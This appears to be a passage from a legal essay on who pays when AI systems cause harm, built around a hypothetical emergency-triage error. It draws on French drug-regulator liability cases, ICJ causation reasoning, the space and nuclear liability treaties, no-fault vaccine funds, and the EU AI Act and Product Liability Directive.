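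In *N° 393902* (2016), the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, held that any fault in how drug regulators use their powers can make the state liable, even if the fault is not serious. It based this standard on what those powers are and why regulators have them. Suspending a drug requires a judgement about its risks and benefits, but the court did not treat that as a reason for immunity. According to a public summary by the Conseil d'État, the court has applied the same standard to the supervision of medical devices. Some triage software counts as a medical device.

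According to the Tribunal administratif de Paris, the state was at fault for leaving Mediator on the market only from 7 July 1999, the day a national commission discussed the drug. A regional drug-safety centre had pointed out in 1995 that Mediator's ingredient resembled the appetite suppressants, but nobody then knew of serious side effects, and the authorities had begun an inquiry. By the middle of 1999, they had evidence of side effects and of the amount of norfenfluramine in patients' blood.

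The government argued that Servier's misconduct should reduce the compensation the state had to pay. An appeal court in Paris had refused any reduction, and the Conseil d'État overturned that part of its ruling. When the state works closely with another body to provide a public service, it cannot use that body's faults to reduce what it pays, but it can use the faults of a company that it merely supervises. *Amiante*, a commentary on a 2015 asbestos case, shows that the state can still be liable for its own failings as a rule-maker even when the company, in that case a shipbuilder, has committed an inexcusable fault.

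In 2017 the Paris appeal court set the state's share of liability for Mediator at 30%, as reported in AP-HP's *Cour administrative d'appel de Paris, 04 août 2017, n° 16PA00157 et 16PA03634* (2017). The judges considered Servier's misconduct serious and prolonged. The state's fault had grown worse over the decade as new evidence arrived, but so had Servier's, because it kept selling the drug while learning of more cases of heart and lung disease. The patient who brought the claim received nothing, because an expert found that Mediator had not harmed her physically and she could not prove that it had caused her anxiety.

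If the state's share is 30%, a patient with €100,000 of damage receives €30,000 from the state and must claim the other €70,000 from Servier separately. Under the approach that the Conseil d'État rejected, the state would have paid all €100,000 and then pursued the company, according to Le Quotidien du Pharmacien's *Mediator : le Conseil d'État exonère en partie l'État*. The patient receives the full €100,000 under either approach if the company can pay. If it is bankrupt, the patient loses €70,000 under the French rule, but the state would bear that loss under the alternative.

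The firm that built the triage tool is much smaller than Servier, so in France the woman might end up with less than a third of her damages unless the firm was insured or a no-fault fund covered the rest. The rule on public services could help her a little. If the government had hired the hospital to run the district's emergency room, the state might not be able to use the hospital's mistakes to reduce its share, though it could probably still use the software company's.

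### Asking for an order instead of money

A court can also order a government to regulate better without awarding anyone compensation. In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on the rights to life and to private and family life, and let the government choose how to meet the target. The Urgenda foundation, which brought the case, did not need to prove that Dutch emissions had injured any particular person.

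A patients' group could similarly ask the court to order the health ministry to introduce tests for triage tools. The order would help future patients, but the woman would get no money from it for her rehabilitation. The group would also have trouble specifying what the court should order, because there is no accepted figure for how often a triage tool may be wrong. The Dutch judges, by contrast, could take their 25% figure from a range that scientists and governments had long used for developed countries.

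American courts are more cautious about such orders. They can order an agency to take a specific step that the law requires, but not to do its job better in general. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court found that the Environmental Protection Agency had given inadequate reasons for refusing to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency had to reconsider, but the court did not tell it what to decide.

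### Whether a proper rule would have spared the patient

The International Court of Justice's climate opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), explains in paragraph 433 that a state can be responsible for a breach that causes no damage. Causation matters only when someone claims reparation for an injury. The woman's government could therefore have been in breach from the day it let hospitals use untested tools, but it would owe her compensation only if that failure caused her injury.

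The court required "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. What counts as sufficient can vary with the rule that the state broke and the type of injury. The court rejected some governments' argument that nobody could prove causation for climate change because so many countries contribute to it. It also rejected other governments' request that it presume causation.

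Other causes do not excuse a state, so the government could not avoid responsibility for the triage error merely because the hospital, the builder and the nurse also contributed to it. In paragraph 430 the court added that judges can divide responsibility for an injury among those who caused it, and that a claimant can pursue one responsible state without pursuing the others.

The court also distinguished between two causal questions. Scientists can often say whether climate change contributed to a heatwave, but a claimant still has to show how far a particular state's breach caused the damage. In the hospital case, researchers can show that a tool ranks patients wrongly, but it is much harder to show that a particular patient would have escaped injury if the government had passed a rule.

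Suppose faulty triage systems injure 40 people in a year, and a proper testing rule would have cut that to 25. The government's failure to make that rule caused 15 of the injuries. If nothing distinguishes the patients from one another, each has a 37.5% chance of being someone the rule would have saved. In English and American courts, claimants usually have to show that the breach more likely than not caused their injury, so all 40 would lose, including the 15 injured because of the omission.

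If the rule would have cut the number of injuries from 40 to 10, the state's omission accounts for 30 of the 40, or 75%. Each of the 40 injured people can then show that the omission probably caused their injury, including the 10 who would have been injured even with the rule.

Under *proportional recovery*, a court instead awards each person a share of their loss equal to the probability that the omission caused it. If each injury costs €100,000, the two methods produce these results:

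| Injuries under a proper rule | Cost of the injuries the omission caused | All-or-nothing awards | Proportional awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | €1.5 million | Nothing | €37,500 each, €1.5 million in total |
| 10 | €3 million | €100,000 each, €4 million in total | €75,000 each, €3 million in total |

Proportional recovery makes the government pay for exactly the harm its omission caused. The all-or-nothing rule gives it a poor incentive near the halfway point, because it pays nothing if it fails to prevent 19 of the 40 injuries but €4 million if it fails to prevent 21. But proportional awards are inaccurate for every individual. In the first row, 25 people receive €37,500 for injuries the government did not cause, and the other 15 receive well under half of what they lost.

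Legal systems differ on whether to compensate people for a lost chance. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), Britain's highest court refused compensation to a man whose doctor's mistake had reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. French administrative courts compensate patients for such losses, and since 2007 the Conseil d'État has calculated the award as the corresponding fraction of the damage.

The European Court of Human Rights uses a looser test for states that failed to protect someone. In *E. and Others v United Kingdom* (2002), social services had not properly monitored a convicted abuser who went on abusing his stepchildren. The court required only that reasonable measures would have had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome. A 37.5% chance might well satisfy that test, if the woman first showed that her government had breached its duty.

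The calculation depends heavily on what the court assumes the missing rule would have done. Both rows of the table could describe the same country, because the rule might prevent 30 injuries if every hospital obeyed it but 15 if only half did. The government would argue for the lower figure as the realistic one, which would defeat every claim. The patients could reply that the government also had a duty to enforce the rule, and should not benefit from assuming that it would have neglected that duty too.

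A proper rule might also injure some people whom the old tools ranked correctly, since correcting one kind of error can introduce another. Suppose 5 of the 25 people injured under the rule would be new victims. Then the rule would have saved 20 of the original 40, so the chance that it would have saved any one of them is 50%, still just short of "more likely than not". A court that looked only at the totals would put that chance at 37.5%.

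Evidence about individual patients can change the result even more. Suppose 16 of the 40 patients had stigmatising labels in their records, as the woman did, and the rule would have prevented 14 of their injuries but only one of the other 24. The chance that it would have prevented her injury is then 14 in 16, or 87.5%, so she would win under the all-or-nothing rule. For a patient without a label, the chance is about 4%.

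This kind of evidence is easier to produce for software than it was for Mediator. An expert can put the woman's record through the triage tool with and without the label, many times if the tool's answers vary, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the pill. The expert would need the same version of the model, the builder's instructions and the hospital's logs, which belong to three different organisations. If the developer has retired the model, the best evidence may no longer exist. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) argues that the opacity of AI systems and their long supply chains systematically disadvantage claimants in obtaining evidence.

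A claim by one state against another can sometimes avoid the problem, because a government that claims for all 40 of its injured citizens does not have to identify which 15 the omission injured. In 2022 the ICJ ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for damage during a war. It awarded a single sum for deaths and injuries, though the evidence did not establish exactly how many Uganda had caused. But the court treated this as exceptional, and a claimant would still need some evidence for an estimate such as 15.

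### Should regulators be liable?

The argument for immunity is strongest when a claim challenges a regulator's priorities. If the families in *Varig* had won, the FAA would have had a reason to move engineers from other work to examine more waste bins. The judges had detailed evidence about one fire, but not about the accidents those engineers might have prevented elsewhere. An AI regulator with a small staff has to make similar choices, such as whether to examine triage tools or self-driving cars.

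Liability might also make regulators too defensive. A patient injured by a bad triage tool can sue the agency that approved it, but a patient who would have been treated sooner if the agency had not delayed a good tool will probably never know. An agency that fears lawsuits therefore has a reason to delay good tools along with bad ones. Claims against regulators can also become routine. *Do not attack the watchdog! Banking supervisor's liability after Peter Paul* (2005) reports that most European bank failures by then seemed to lead to claims against the supervisor.

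But this is a prediction about how officials behave, and there are reasons to doubt that the effect is large. The public treasury usually pays the damages, not the official who made the decision. In France, any fault by the medicines regulator can make the state liable, yet the country continues to approve medicines. This shows that such a system can work, though France might approve them faster with immunity. In the Mediator case, patients would have been better off with a more defensive regulator.

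Liability gives a government a financial reason to act on bad news, and a lawsuit can force it to disclose what its officials knew. But much of this depends on the rule of causation. In the example with 25 injuries, a government without immunity would still pay nothing under the all-or-nothing rule, however careless it had been. A country that wanted its regulators to bear the cost of their omissions would have to allow proportional awards as well as lawsuits.

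The objection that courts should not set policy is much less convincing once a regulator has evidence of a particular danger and does nothing. The French courts applied roughly this distinction when they held the state liable from 1999 but not from 1995. French law also required the medicines agency to collect and assess reports of harmful effects, which made it harder for the state to escape liability by staying uninformed.

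A legislature that prefers the American approach could get a similar result by giving its AI regulator a few specific duties, such as reviewing every report of a serious triage injury within 30 days. An agency that left such a report unread would have no immunity under *Berkovitz*, and a judge could establish that the report went unread without deciding how many inspectors the agency should employ.

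## Treaties that make states answer or pay for private risks

Anyone who sues over the triage tool must prove afterwards whose act it was, what officials should have known, and whether a proper rule would have helped. For a few dangerous technologies, governments settled some of these questions in advance. Under the space treaties, a state pays for damage on the ground even if a private company owned the satellite. The nuclear treaties make one company liable for each reactor and require it to hold insurance, which public money supplements in some countries. Vaccine funds compensate injured patients whether or not anyone was careless.

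### A state behind every satellite

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty (United Nations, 2002) makes each state responsible for its "national activities" in space, whether a government agency or a private company carries them out. The state must also authorise private activities and supervise them continuously. If a private satellite company breaks the treaty, its government is responsible as it would be for its own space agency, which removes most of the argument about attribution.

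Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty and the Liability Convention of 1972 govern compensation. The Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant must prove that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. If one country's satellite hits another's in orbit, the claimant must also prove fault.

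Under the Liability Convention, a country is a launching state if it launches a space object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Suppose one government pays another to launch a satellite from the second country's coast, and a fuel tank lands on a house in a third country. The third country can claim the full cost from either government, and the two must then settle who bears it. The Convention sets no upper limit on compensation, and the claimant does not have to go through the launching state's courts first.

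An AI treaty that copied these rules would leave some patients without compensation. The Liability Convention does not cover the launching state's own nationals, so under such a treaty an American patient could not claim from the United States for the mistakes of an American model. A foreign patient would need a government willing to make the claim. If the two governments could not settle it within a year, either could ask for a claims commission, but its award would be only a recommendation unless both had agreed to be bound.

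### What Canada recovered for Cosmos 954

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. Some fragments were radioactive enough to kill. Canada's statement of claim, reprinted in JAXA's *Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), describes a search that lasted until October.

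The search and clean-up cost Canada nearly C$14 million, but it claimed only C$6,041,174.70. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982) explains that Canada left out what it would have spent on the same staff and equipment anyway, and did not ask for interest. In April 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million, about half of the claim and a fifth of the total cost. The settlement did not expressly acknowledge legal liability.

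Because liability was absolute, Canada did not have to prove that Soviet engineers had designed the reactor carelessly. It still had to show damage, which the Liability Convention defines as death, injury, or loss of or damage to property. Canada's claim listed no injuries or wrecked buildings, so it argued that radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. Australia would find it harder to argue that the taking of data from the Medicare portal was damage to property. An AI treaty would need a definition of damage that covered stolen data and interrupted services.

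The case is also weak evidence of what governments would pay for damage caused by private companies, because Cosmos 954 belonged to the Soviet state. According to Schwartz and Berlin, no state had previously brought a claim against another for damage caused by a falling space object. They cite a 1979 newspaper count that found only one casualty, a cow in Cuba, in at least 45 cases of debris from one country's launches turning up in another.

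### One operator for every reactor

A reactor has a designer, a builder, fuel suppliers and many subcontractors, so a nuclear accident could easily produce the problem of many hands. The 1960 Paris Convention avoids this by making one company, the operator, liable for all the damage. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Paris Convention on Third Party Liability in the Field of Nuclear Energy* (2022) defines the operator as whoever the public authority designates or recognises. Victims must prove that the accident caused their damage, but not that the operator was at fault. If a supplier's faulty valve caused the accident, the operator still pays, and victims cannot sue the supplier. Lawyers call this *channelling*. The operator can recover the money from someone who caused the damage on purpose, or from a supplier that agreed in a contract to repay it.

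The operator must also hold insurance or other financial security. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *New treaties to strengthen rights of people affected by nuclear accidents* (2021) sets out the amounts that have applied since 2022. Countries must make operators liable for at least €700 million per accident, with lower minimums for low-risk sites and transport. If the insurance falls short of what the law requires, the state where the installation is located must ensure that victims are paid. Under a supplementary convention signed in Brussels, that state contributes up to €500 million more and all member states together contribute up to another €300 million, bringing the total available to €1.5 billion.

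The 1963 Vienna Convention also channels liability to the operator and has more members, but it leaves countries freer to set their own limits, as Tran notes. For decades the Paris and Vienna systems were separate, so victims in a member country of one did not automatically have rights when an accident happened in a member country of the other. A 1988 protocol links the two systems for states that join it.

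In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 relies much more on the industry's own money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident at any site costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to about $158 million per reactor, for a total of about $15.5 billion across both layers. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to $16.3 billion. Above that, Congress decides whether to pay more, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

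The reactor owners pay into the second layer only after an accident. They pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. The annual limit protects the owners from a sudden bill, but it could delay compensation for victims.

No American nuclear accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and litigation, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses long before disputes over the causes ended. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima accident caused more than $90 billion in damages to the public, and the Japanese government had to intervene. A similar American accident, with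 releases from three reactors at one site, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion.

Channelling gives victims a clear defendant, but it also protects a negligent supplier from being sued. Tran reports that Germany and Austria contested the rule when governments drafted the Paris Convention. Critics objected that the rule put efficiency ahead of justice and placed more risk on operators than they could bear.

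### Funds that pay without a finding of fault

Kevan Berkovitz's family had to allege that officials had broken a mandatory rule before an American court would hear their claim over his polio vaccine. Claimants have to show much less under a no-fault fund. In the United States, an excise tax on every dose pays for the fund, and certain injuries are presumed to be caused by the vaccine unless the evidence shows otherwise. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, notes that about 60% of the fund's awards are settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

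The World Health Organization and its partners set up a similar international scheme for Covid-19 vaccines. Tran explains that it offered compensation even in conflict zones and in countries without reliable courts or insurers. A patient there might win a lawsuit but never receive any money.

If software had placed a patient who turned out to have a serious infection in one of the two least urgent levels, a triage fund could presume that the ranking had caused any injury from the delay. The woman would not have to find the right version of the model or prove what a better regulator would have done. In the earlier example of 40 injuries a year at €100,000 each, the fund would pay all 40 patients in full, for a total of €4 million. If hospitals used the software to rank two million patients a year, a levy of €2 per patient would cover the awards, though not the fund's running costs.

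Some patients would get money for injuries that the delay did not cause, and careful and careless hospitals would pay the same levy. The fund could address the second problem by charging more for tools with worse records, but it would then need to find out which tool made each mistake.

### A hypothetical $12 billion accident

A fund financed by a small levy can handle many modest injuries, but a single very large loss needs layers of compensation like those for nuclear power. Suppose an AI agent that manages hospital records malfunctions and corrupts records at several hospital networks at once. Operations stop, patients die, and the total loss is $12 billion. The law has named one company as the operator, required it to carry $0.5 billion of insurance, and set up an industry pool that pays up to $5 billion.

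| Layer | Who pays | Amount | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator's cover | The named operator's insurer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Industry pool | All member companies | $5 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Remainder | The victims, unless the state pays | $6.5 billion | $12 billion |

If the state pays nothing and the law caps the companies' liability, victims recover about $45,800 of every $100,000 they lost. Covering the rest would cost a country of 50 million people $130 per person, which is much closer to what Fleming calls a burdensome liability than the two cents per person for a single triage claim.

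The size of the pool depends on who belongs to it. If it had five members, each would owe $1 billion. If the company at fault was a member and went bankrupt, the pool would shrink to $4 billion and the remainder would grow to $7.5 billion. American reactor owners can raise three times as much with a far smaller payment per reactor, because 95 reactors share the cost. An AI pool could also include thousands of deployers, but it would then have to collect from clinics and small software firms.

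The existing systems would treat a $12 billion loss differently. The American nuclear layers would cover all of it, though slowly. The Paris and Brussels conventions guarantee €1.5 billion, and individual countries may provide more. Under the Liability Convention, a launching state would owe foreign victims the full amount but its own citizens nothing.

### Who would be the operator of an AI system?

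There are few reactors, they stay in one place, and nobody can run one without a licence. In the hospital case, the authorities could name the developer, the builder or the hospital as the operator. The hospital could not pay for a large accident, and the builder may be too small to do so. The developer is the most likely to have the money but has little say in how staff use the tool. Tran considers choosing where to channel liability close to infeasible, because the contributions are hard to trace and many downstream companies are start-ups.

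It would be easier to name an operator for each product than for AI as a whole. A regulator that approved triage tools could require one company, probably the builder, to accept liability for each tool and insure against it. The builder could pass some of the cost to the developer by contract. But if that company were exclusively liable, the woman could not sue the hospital, and a hospital that patients could not sue might spend less on testing. A law could instead require one company to pay first while still allowing claims against the others.

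The explanatory text accompanying the Paris Convention limits it to exceptional risks for which ordinary liability law is unsuitable, and excludes even nuclear risks that existing legal processes can handle. By that standard, a single wrong ranking belongs in the ordinary courts or a no-fault fund, while the corrupted hospital records might justify something like the nuclear system. A treaty would need to define the boundary between these two kinds of case. Tran expects disputes even over what counts as an "AI incident".

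Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would be even harder to apply to everyday uses of AI. A government can continuously supervise a few satellite companies, but not every clinic, school and household that uses a chatbot.

### Training runs and rocket launches

Frontier training runs look more like space launches. Few companies can afford them, and they need large data centres, whose location and owner can be identified. A treaty could therefore define a "training state" much as the Liability Convention defines a launching state, and include the country whose territory or facility the developer uses. If an American company trained a model in a data centre in another country, a victim's government might be able to claim compensation from either country.

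A training run can be compared to a launch even if the harm comes later. Cosmos 954 fell four months after its launch, and the Soviet Union was still the launching state. The Liability Convention ties liability to the launch because that is when a state has the best chance to refuse permission.

An AI model is harder to track after release than a satellite is after launch. Cosmos 954 was a single object, and one of the fragments that searchers found in Canada had Cyrillic lettering. A model can run in thousands of places at once, and users can alter an open-weight model until its origin is hard to establish. It would be harsh to make the developer's home state pay for whatever a foreign criminal gang did with a modified copy. But if the treaty ended the state's liability as soon as someone modified the model, home states would argue that almost every deployer had modified it.

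The comparison works best when the harm happens during training or testing, before the developer releases anything. After the Medicare break-in, for example, a treaty like the Liability Convention but with a wider definition of damage would have let Australia claim its clean-up costs from the United States without proving what American officials knew. The United States would then have had a financial reason to find out how its developers tested their models.

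Such a treaty could also take the victim's own conduct into account. The Liability Convention reduces what a launching state owes to the extent that gross negligence by the claimant state or the people it represents caused the damage. Under a similar rule, a hospital that kept using a model after its own tests showed dangerous errors might lose part of its compensation.

### Proposals for AI, and who would subsidise whom

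Recent proposals borrow more from nuclear power and vaccines than from space. Tran cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, wanted governments to force AI companies to buy nuclear-style insurance. Hilbert, writing mainly about American law, suggests several models for harm with many contributors: a levy like the vaccine tax, a compulsory insurance pool like the nuclear one, or a rule from environmental clean-ups that makes each contributor liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. These would supplement ordinary lawsuits.

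Tran concluded in January 2026 that international arrangements for AI will probably need several layers, including strict liability, pooled compensation and risk-sharing between states, but did not propose a specific design. The lowest layer may be the easiest to build, because private insurers have begun to sell cover for some of the smaller risks, such as losses from chatbots that make things up.

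The top layer is the most controversial. Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability limits an unjustified subsidy, because the nuclear industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money and may be paid sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. Tran thinks the objection is stronger for AI, because private companies develop it largely for profit and its public benefits are less clear than those of vaccines. State cover would let the companies keep the profits while taxpayers bore the losses.

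In the $12 billion example, however, if the law caps the companies' liability at $5.5 billion and the state refuses to pay the rest, the victims bear the other $6.5 billion and subsidise the industry in the taxpayers' place. Removing the cap, as some members of the Paris Convention have done for nuclear operators, would make the companies pay if they had enough assets, which is more likely for a frontier developer than for a small builder.

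A government could also charge for its promise to pay. If the chance of such an accident were 1% a year, the expected cost of covering the remainder would be $65 million a year, which the state could collect from the industry in advance. Nobody has a reliable figure for the chance, so the fee would be partly a guess, but charging nothing in effect assumes that the chance is zero. A government that makes no promise may still have to pay, as Japan did after Fukushima.

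Tran finds more support for public cover where the government is deeply involved in the activity or benefits directly from it. This could apply to the American programme for private hacking of criminals' computers, where it would be hard to deny that taxpayers had a part in the risk.

Countries without a frontier AI developer would gain the most from an international scheme, but it would be of little use to them unless the states that host the developers joined. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted unlimited liability for their space launches, so leading powers sometimes agree to such terms. But governments then owned most of what went into space, so neither country was promising much on behalf of private companies. Tran expects competition between the United States and China to make an AI agreement difficult.

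## Dividing legal duties among developers, deployers and users

No treaty makes states pay for harm from private AI systems, so for now each government has to meet its duty to prevent harm through its own laws. A health ministry cannot test every triage tool itself, but it can require companies and hospitals to test the tools and to pay when someone gets hurt. In both cases, the law has to specify each party's duties. A general rule that triage software must be safe would not have helped the feverish woman if the developer, the builder and the hospital had each assumed that it applied to one of the others.

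### Providers and deployers in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 divides most duties between *providers* and *deployers*. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. In the hospital case, the builder is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. The nurse, as a hospital employee, has no separate duties under the Act. A patient who asks a chatbot about chest pain at home has none either, because people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes are not deployers.

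Most of the Act's detailed rules concern *high-risk* systems, which include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage. The builder of a triage tool must identify foreseeable risks and reduce them, use test data that suit the patients the tool will rank, build in automatic logs, and design the tool so that a person can overrule it. The builder must also state the tool's accuracy and known limits in the instructions, and then certify that the tool meets the requirements. For triage and most other listed uses, the builder can certify the tool without an outside inspector, although a tool that is also a medical device may need one.

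Under Article 26, the hospital must follow the builder's instructions and assign people with enough training, authority and support to oversee the tool. It must monitor the tool, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell patients that the tool helps make decisions about them. If the hospital has reason to think the tool is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the builder and the authorities. The nurse had a full waiting room, so the woman could argue that the hospital assigned the nurse to check the rankings without allowing enough time to do so.

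The label in her record might fall outside both companies' duties. The hospital must make sure that the data it puts into the system are relevant, but only to the extent that it controls them. The hospital kept the label and the builder decided that the software would read it, so each could plausibly claim that the other controlled the input.

The frontier developer has its own duties as the provider of a *general-purpose model*, which can perform many different tasks. Under Article 53, it must give the builder enough documentation to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also keep fuller records for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds duties for the most capable models, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test for and reduce large-scale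 risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Neither article requires the developer to find out whether its model can rank emergency patients.

### How a deployer becomes a provider

A deployer, such as a hospital, can take on the developer's legal duties without meaning to. Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

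A change of purpose is probably the easiest change to make by accident. Suppose the hospital cancels the triage product to save money, and its IT staff write a page of instructions that make a general AI office assistant rank patients instead. The hospital is now the provider of a triage system and has to do the risk assessment, documentation and certification that the builder would have done. A large hospital chain may have staff for this, but a two-doctor clinic may not realise that its legal position has changed.

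The company that supplied the office assistant must then cooperate and give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A supplier can therefore avoid this duty by including one sentence in its terms. The developer in the hospital case would find that difficult, because its terms allow medical products.

Article 25 works less well when a system's purpose changes without anyone deciding to change it. If nurses start typing symptoms into a chatbot on their own phones, the hospital can say that it changed nothing. A court would probably ask whether managers knew about the habit and tolerated it.

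### Which duties apply in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley. The European Commission had proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready. Leaseurope, a federation of leasing companies, gives the new dates for high-risk systems, and the Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the date of two new bans.

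| Rules | Who has the duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Original bans, such as manipulative systems that cause serious harm | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025 |
| General-purpose models | Developers | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models already on the market by then |
| New bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2026 |
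| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, including triage | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI embedded in regulated products | Providers and deployers | 2 August 2028 |

National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a general pause. That is right for frontier developers, whose duties under Articles 53 and 55 stayed in place, but the builder and the hospital have few duties under the Act until December 2027. Until then, the Act imposes more on the frontier developer, which has never heard of the hospital, than on the builder and the hospital, which decided how to use the software there.

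The Omnibus also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That could help a hospital check how its tool treats patients with stigmatising labels, though it does not require any hospital to do so.

A patient who sued a member state over an untested triage tool could cite the postponement of the EU's rules as evidence. EU legislators decided in 2024 that triage software was risky enough to regulate, so a government could hardly claim in 2026 that it had no warning. The government could reply that its medical device and patient safety laws already cover such tools, and that courts usually leave timetables to legislators. The outcome would depend on whether anyone enforced those laws against triage software.

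### Compensation under the EU's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is more useful to the woman than the AI Act, whose duties do not by themselves get her any money. The directive covers products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on a hospital's own computers or on someone else's servers. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless.

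The patient could sue the builder as the manufacturer, and also the developer if the model was a defective component. Each would be liable to her for the whole loss, and neither the nurse's mistake nor a contract with the hospital would reduce that liability. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but published tests of triage errors make that defence hard to use.

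The directive also makes a defect easier to prove. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and presume a defect if it refuses. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. The AI Act's high-risk requirements have been postponed until December 2027, so until then the woman would have to rely on a breach of some other safety rule, such as one for medical devices.

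If the hospital bought its tool before 9 December, the 1985 directive still governs the claim, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive treats software as a product. Neither directive covers the hospital's own mistakes, because a hospital that only uses a tool is not its manufacturer.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in 2022, would have helped with claims against the hospital. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence. If a claimant proved that one of them was at fault, courts could in some cases have presumed that the fault influenced what the system did. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A patient who blames a hospital for ignoring the instructions therefore depends on national law, which differs between the 27 member states.

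### California's rule and the English common law

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. In the hospital case, the developer, the builder and the hospital would all lose that defence. But AB 316 does not make any of them liable or divide the loss between them. Each could still argue that it did not cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that one of the others was more at fault.

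England has so far relied on judge-made law, and the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, thinks it can continue to. The group's 2026 legal statement, summarised on Mondaq, concludes that AI poses no greater difficulties than earlier technologies did, and that courts can extend existing rules by analogy. Contracts will settle most disputes between companies. Where there is no contract, a claimant will usually have to prove negligence, which requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and foreseeable harm caused by that failure.

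The taskforce thinks that the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty of care for unforeseeable or poorly tested uses, because such a model has so many uses. The developer of a single narrow product is more likely to owe one, particularly if it should have known that the tool made errors that doctors would struggle to notice. A developer may also be more likely to owe a duty if it has previously issued updates to address risks, which could discourage companies from fixing faults. Under the EU's directive, by contrast, a manufacturer can be liable for failing to supply a necessary safety update.

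For patients, the most useful part of the statement concerns hospitals. A National Health Service trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool could be liable for a fault in it, even after taking every reasonable step to keep patients safe, because a hospital cannot delegate some of its duties to patients. The trust would have to pay the patient first and then seek a contribution from the developer. If a court applied the same reasoning to triage, the woman could sue the organisation she dealt with and would not need to understand the supply chain behind it.

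There is a good case for leaving the matter to courts in this way, because judges decide on the facts of a real injury and can adjust the standard of care as medical practice changes. The taskforce expects that a professional may sometimes be negligent for using an unsuitable model and sometimes for not using AI at all, a balance that is hard to write into a statute. Legislation is also not necessarily faster. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the rules for triage will apply more than six and a half years later.

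However, a court can act only after somebody has been hurt, has found out that software was involved, and can afford to sue. Many patients who wait too long in an emergency room will never learn why. The European human rights cases also require states to have a working system for protecting patients, and a right to sue is only part of such a system. A government could sensibly leave compensation to the courts and still require hospitals to test triage tools before using them. This would also help the courts, because judges look to professional guidance and testing when deciding what a careful hospital would have done.

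### Hilbert's five layers in the hospital case

A court that finds several parties liable must also divide responsibility among them. Hilbert proposes tracing the human decisions behind an AI system through five layers. At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how much of the responsibility it should carry. A person's share would be larger the more specifically they intended the kind of output that caused the harm.

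| Layer | Decision-maker in the hospital case | Decision to examine |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective | Developer | What it trained the model to achieve |
| 1. Training | Developer | Which data and human feedback shaped the model's treatment of such patients |
| 2. Deployment | Builder and hospital | Letting the tool read old labels, and putting it in an emergency room |
| 3. Use | Nurse | Accepting the ranking |
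| 4. Aftercare | Hospital and builder | Whether to look for wrong rankings and correct them |

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. The developer chose how to weight the die, though not which side came up, so it is responsible for risks it should have expected from that design. The builder and the hospital then chose to use the model in an emergency room.

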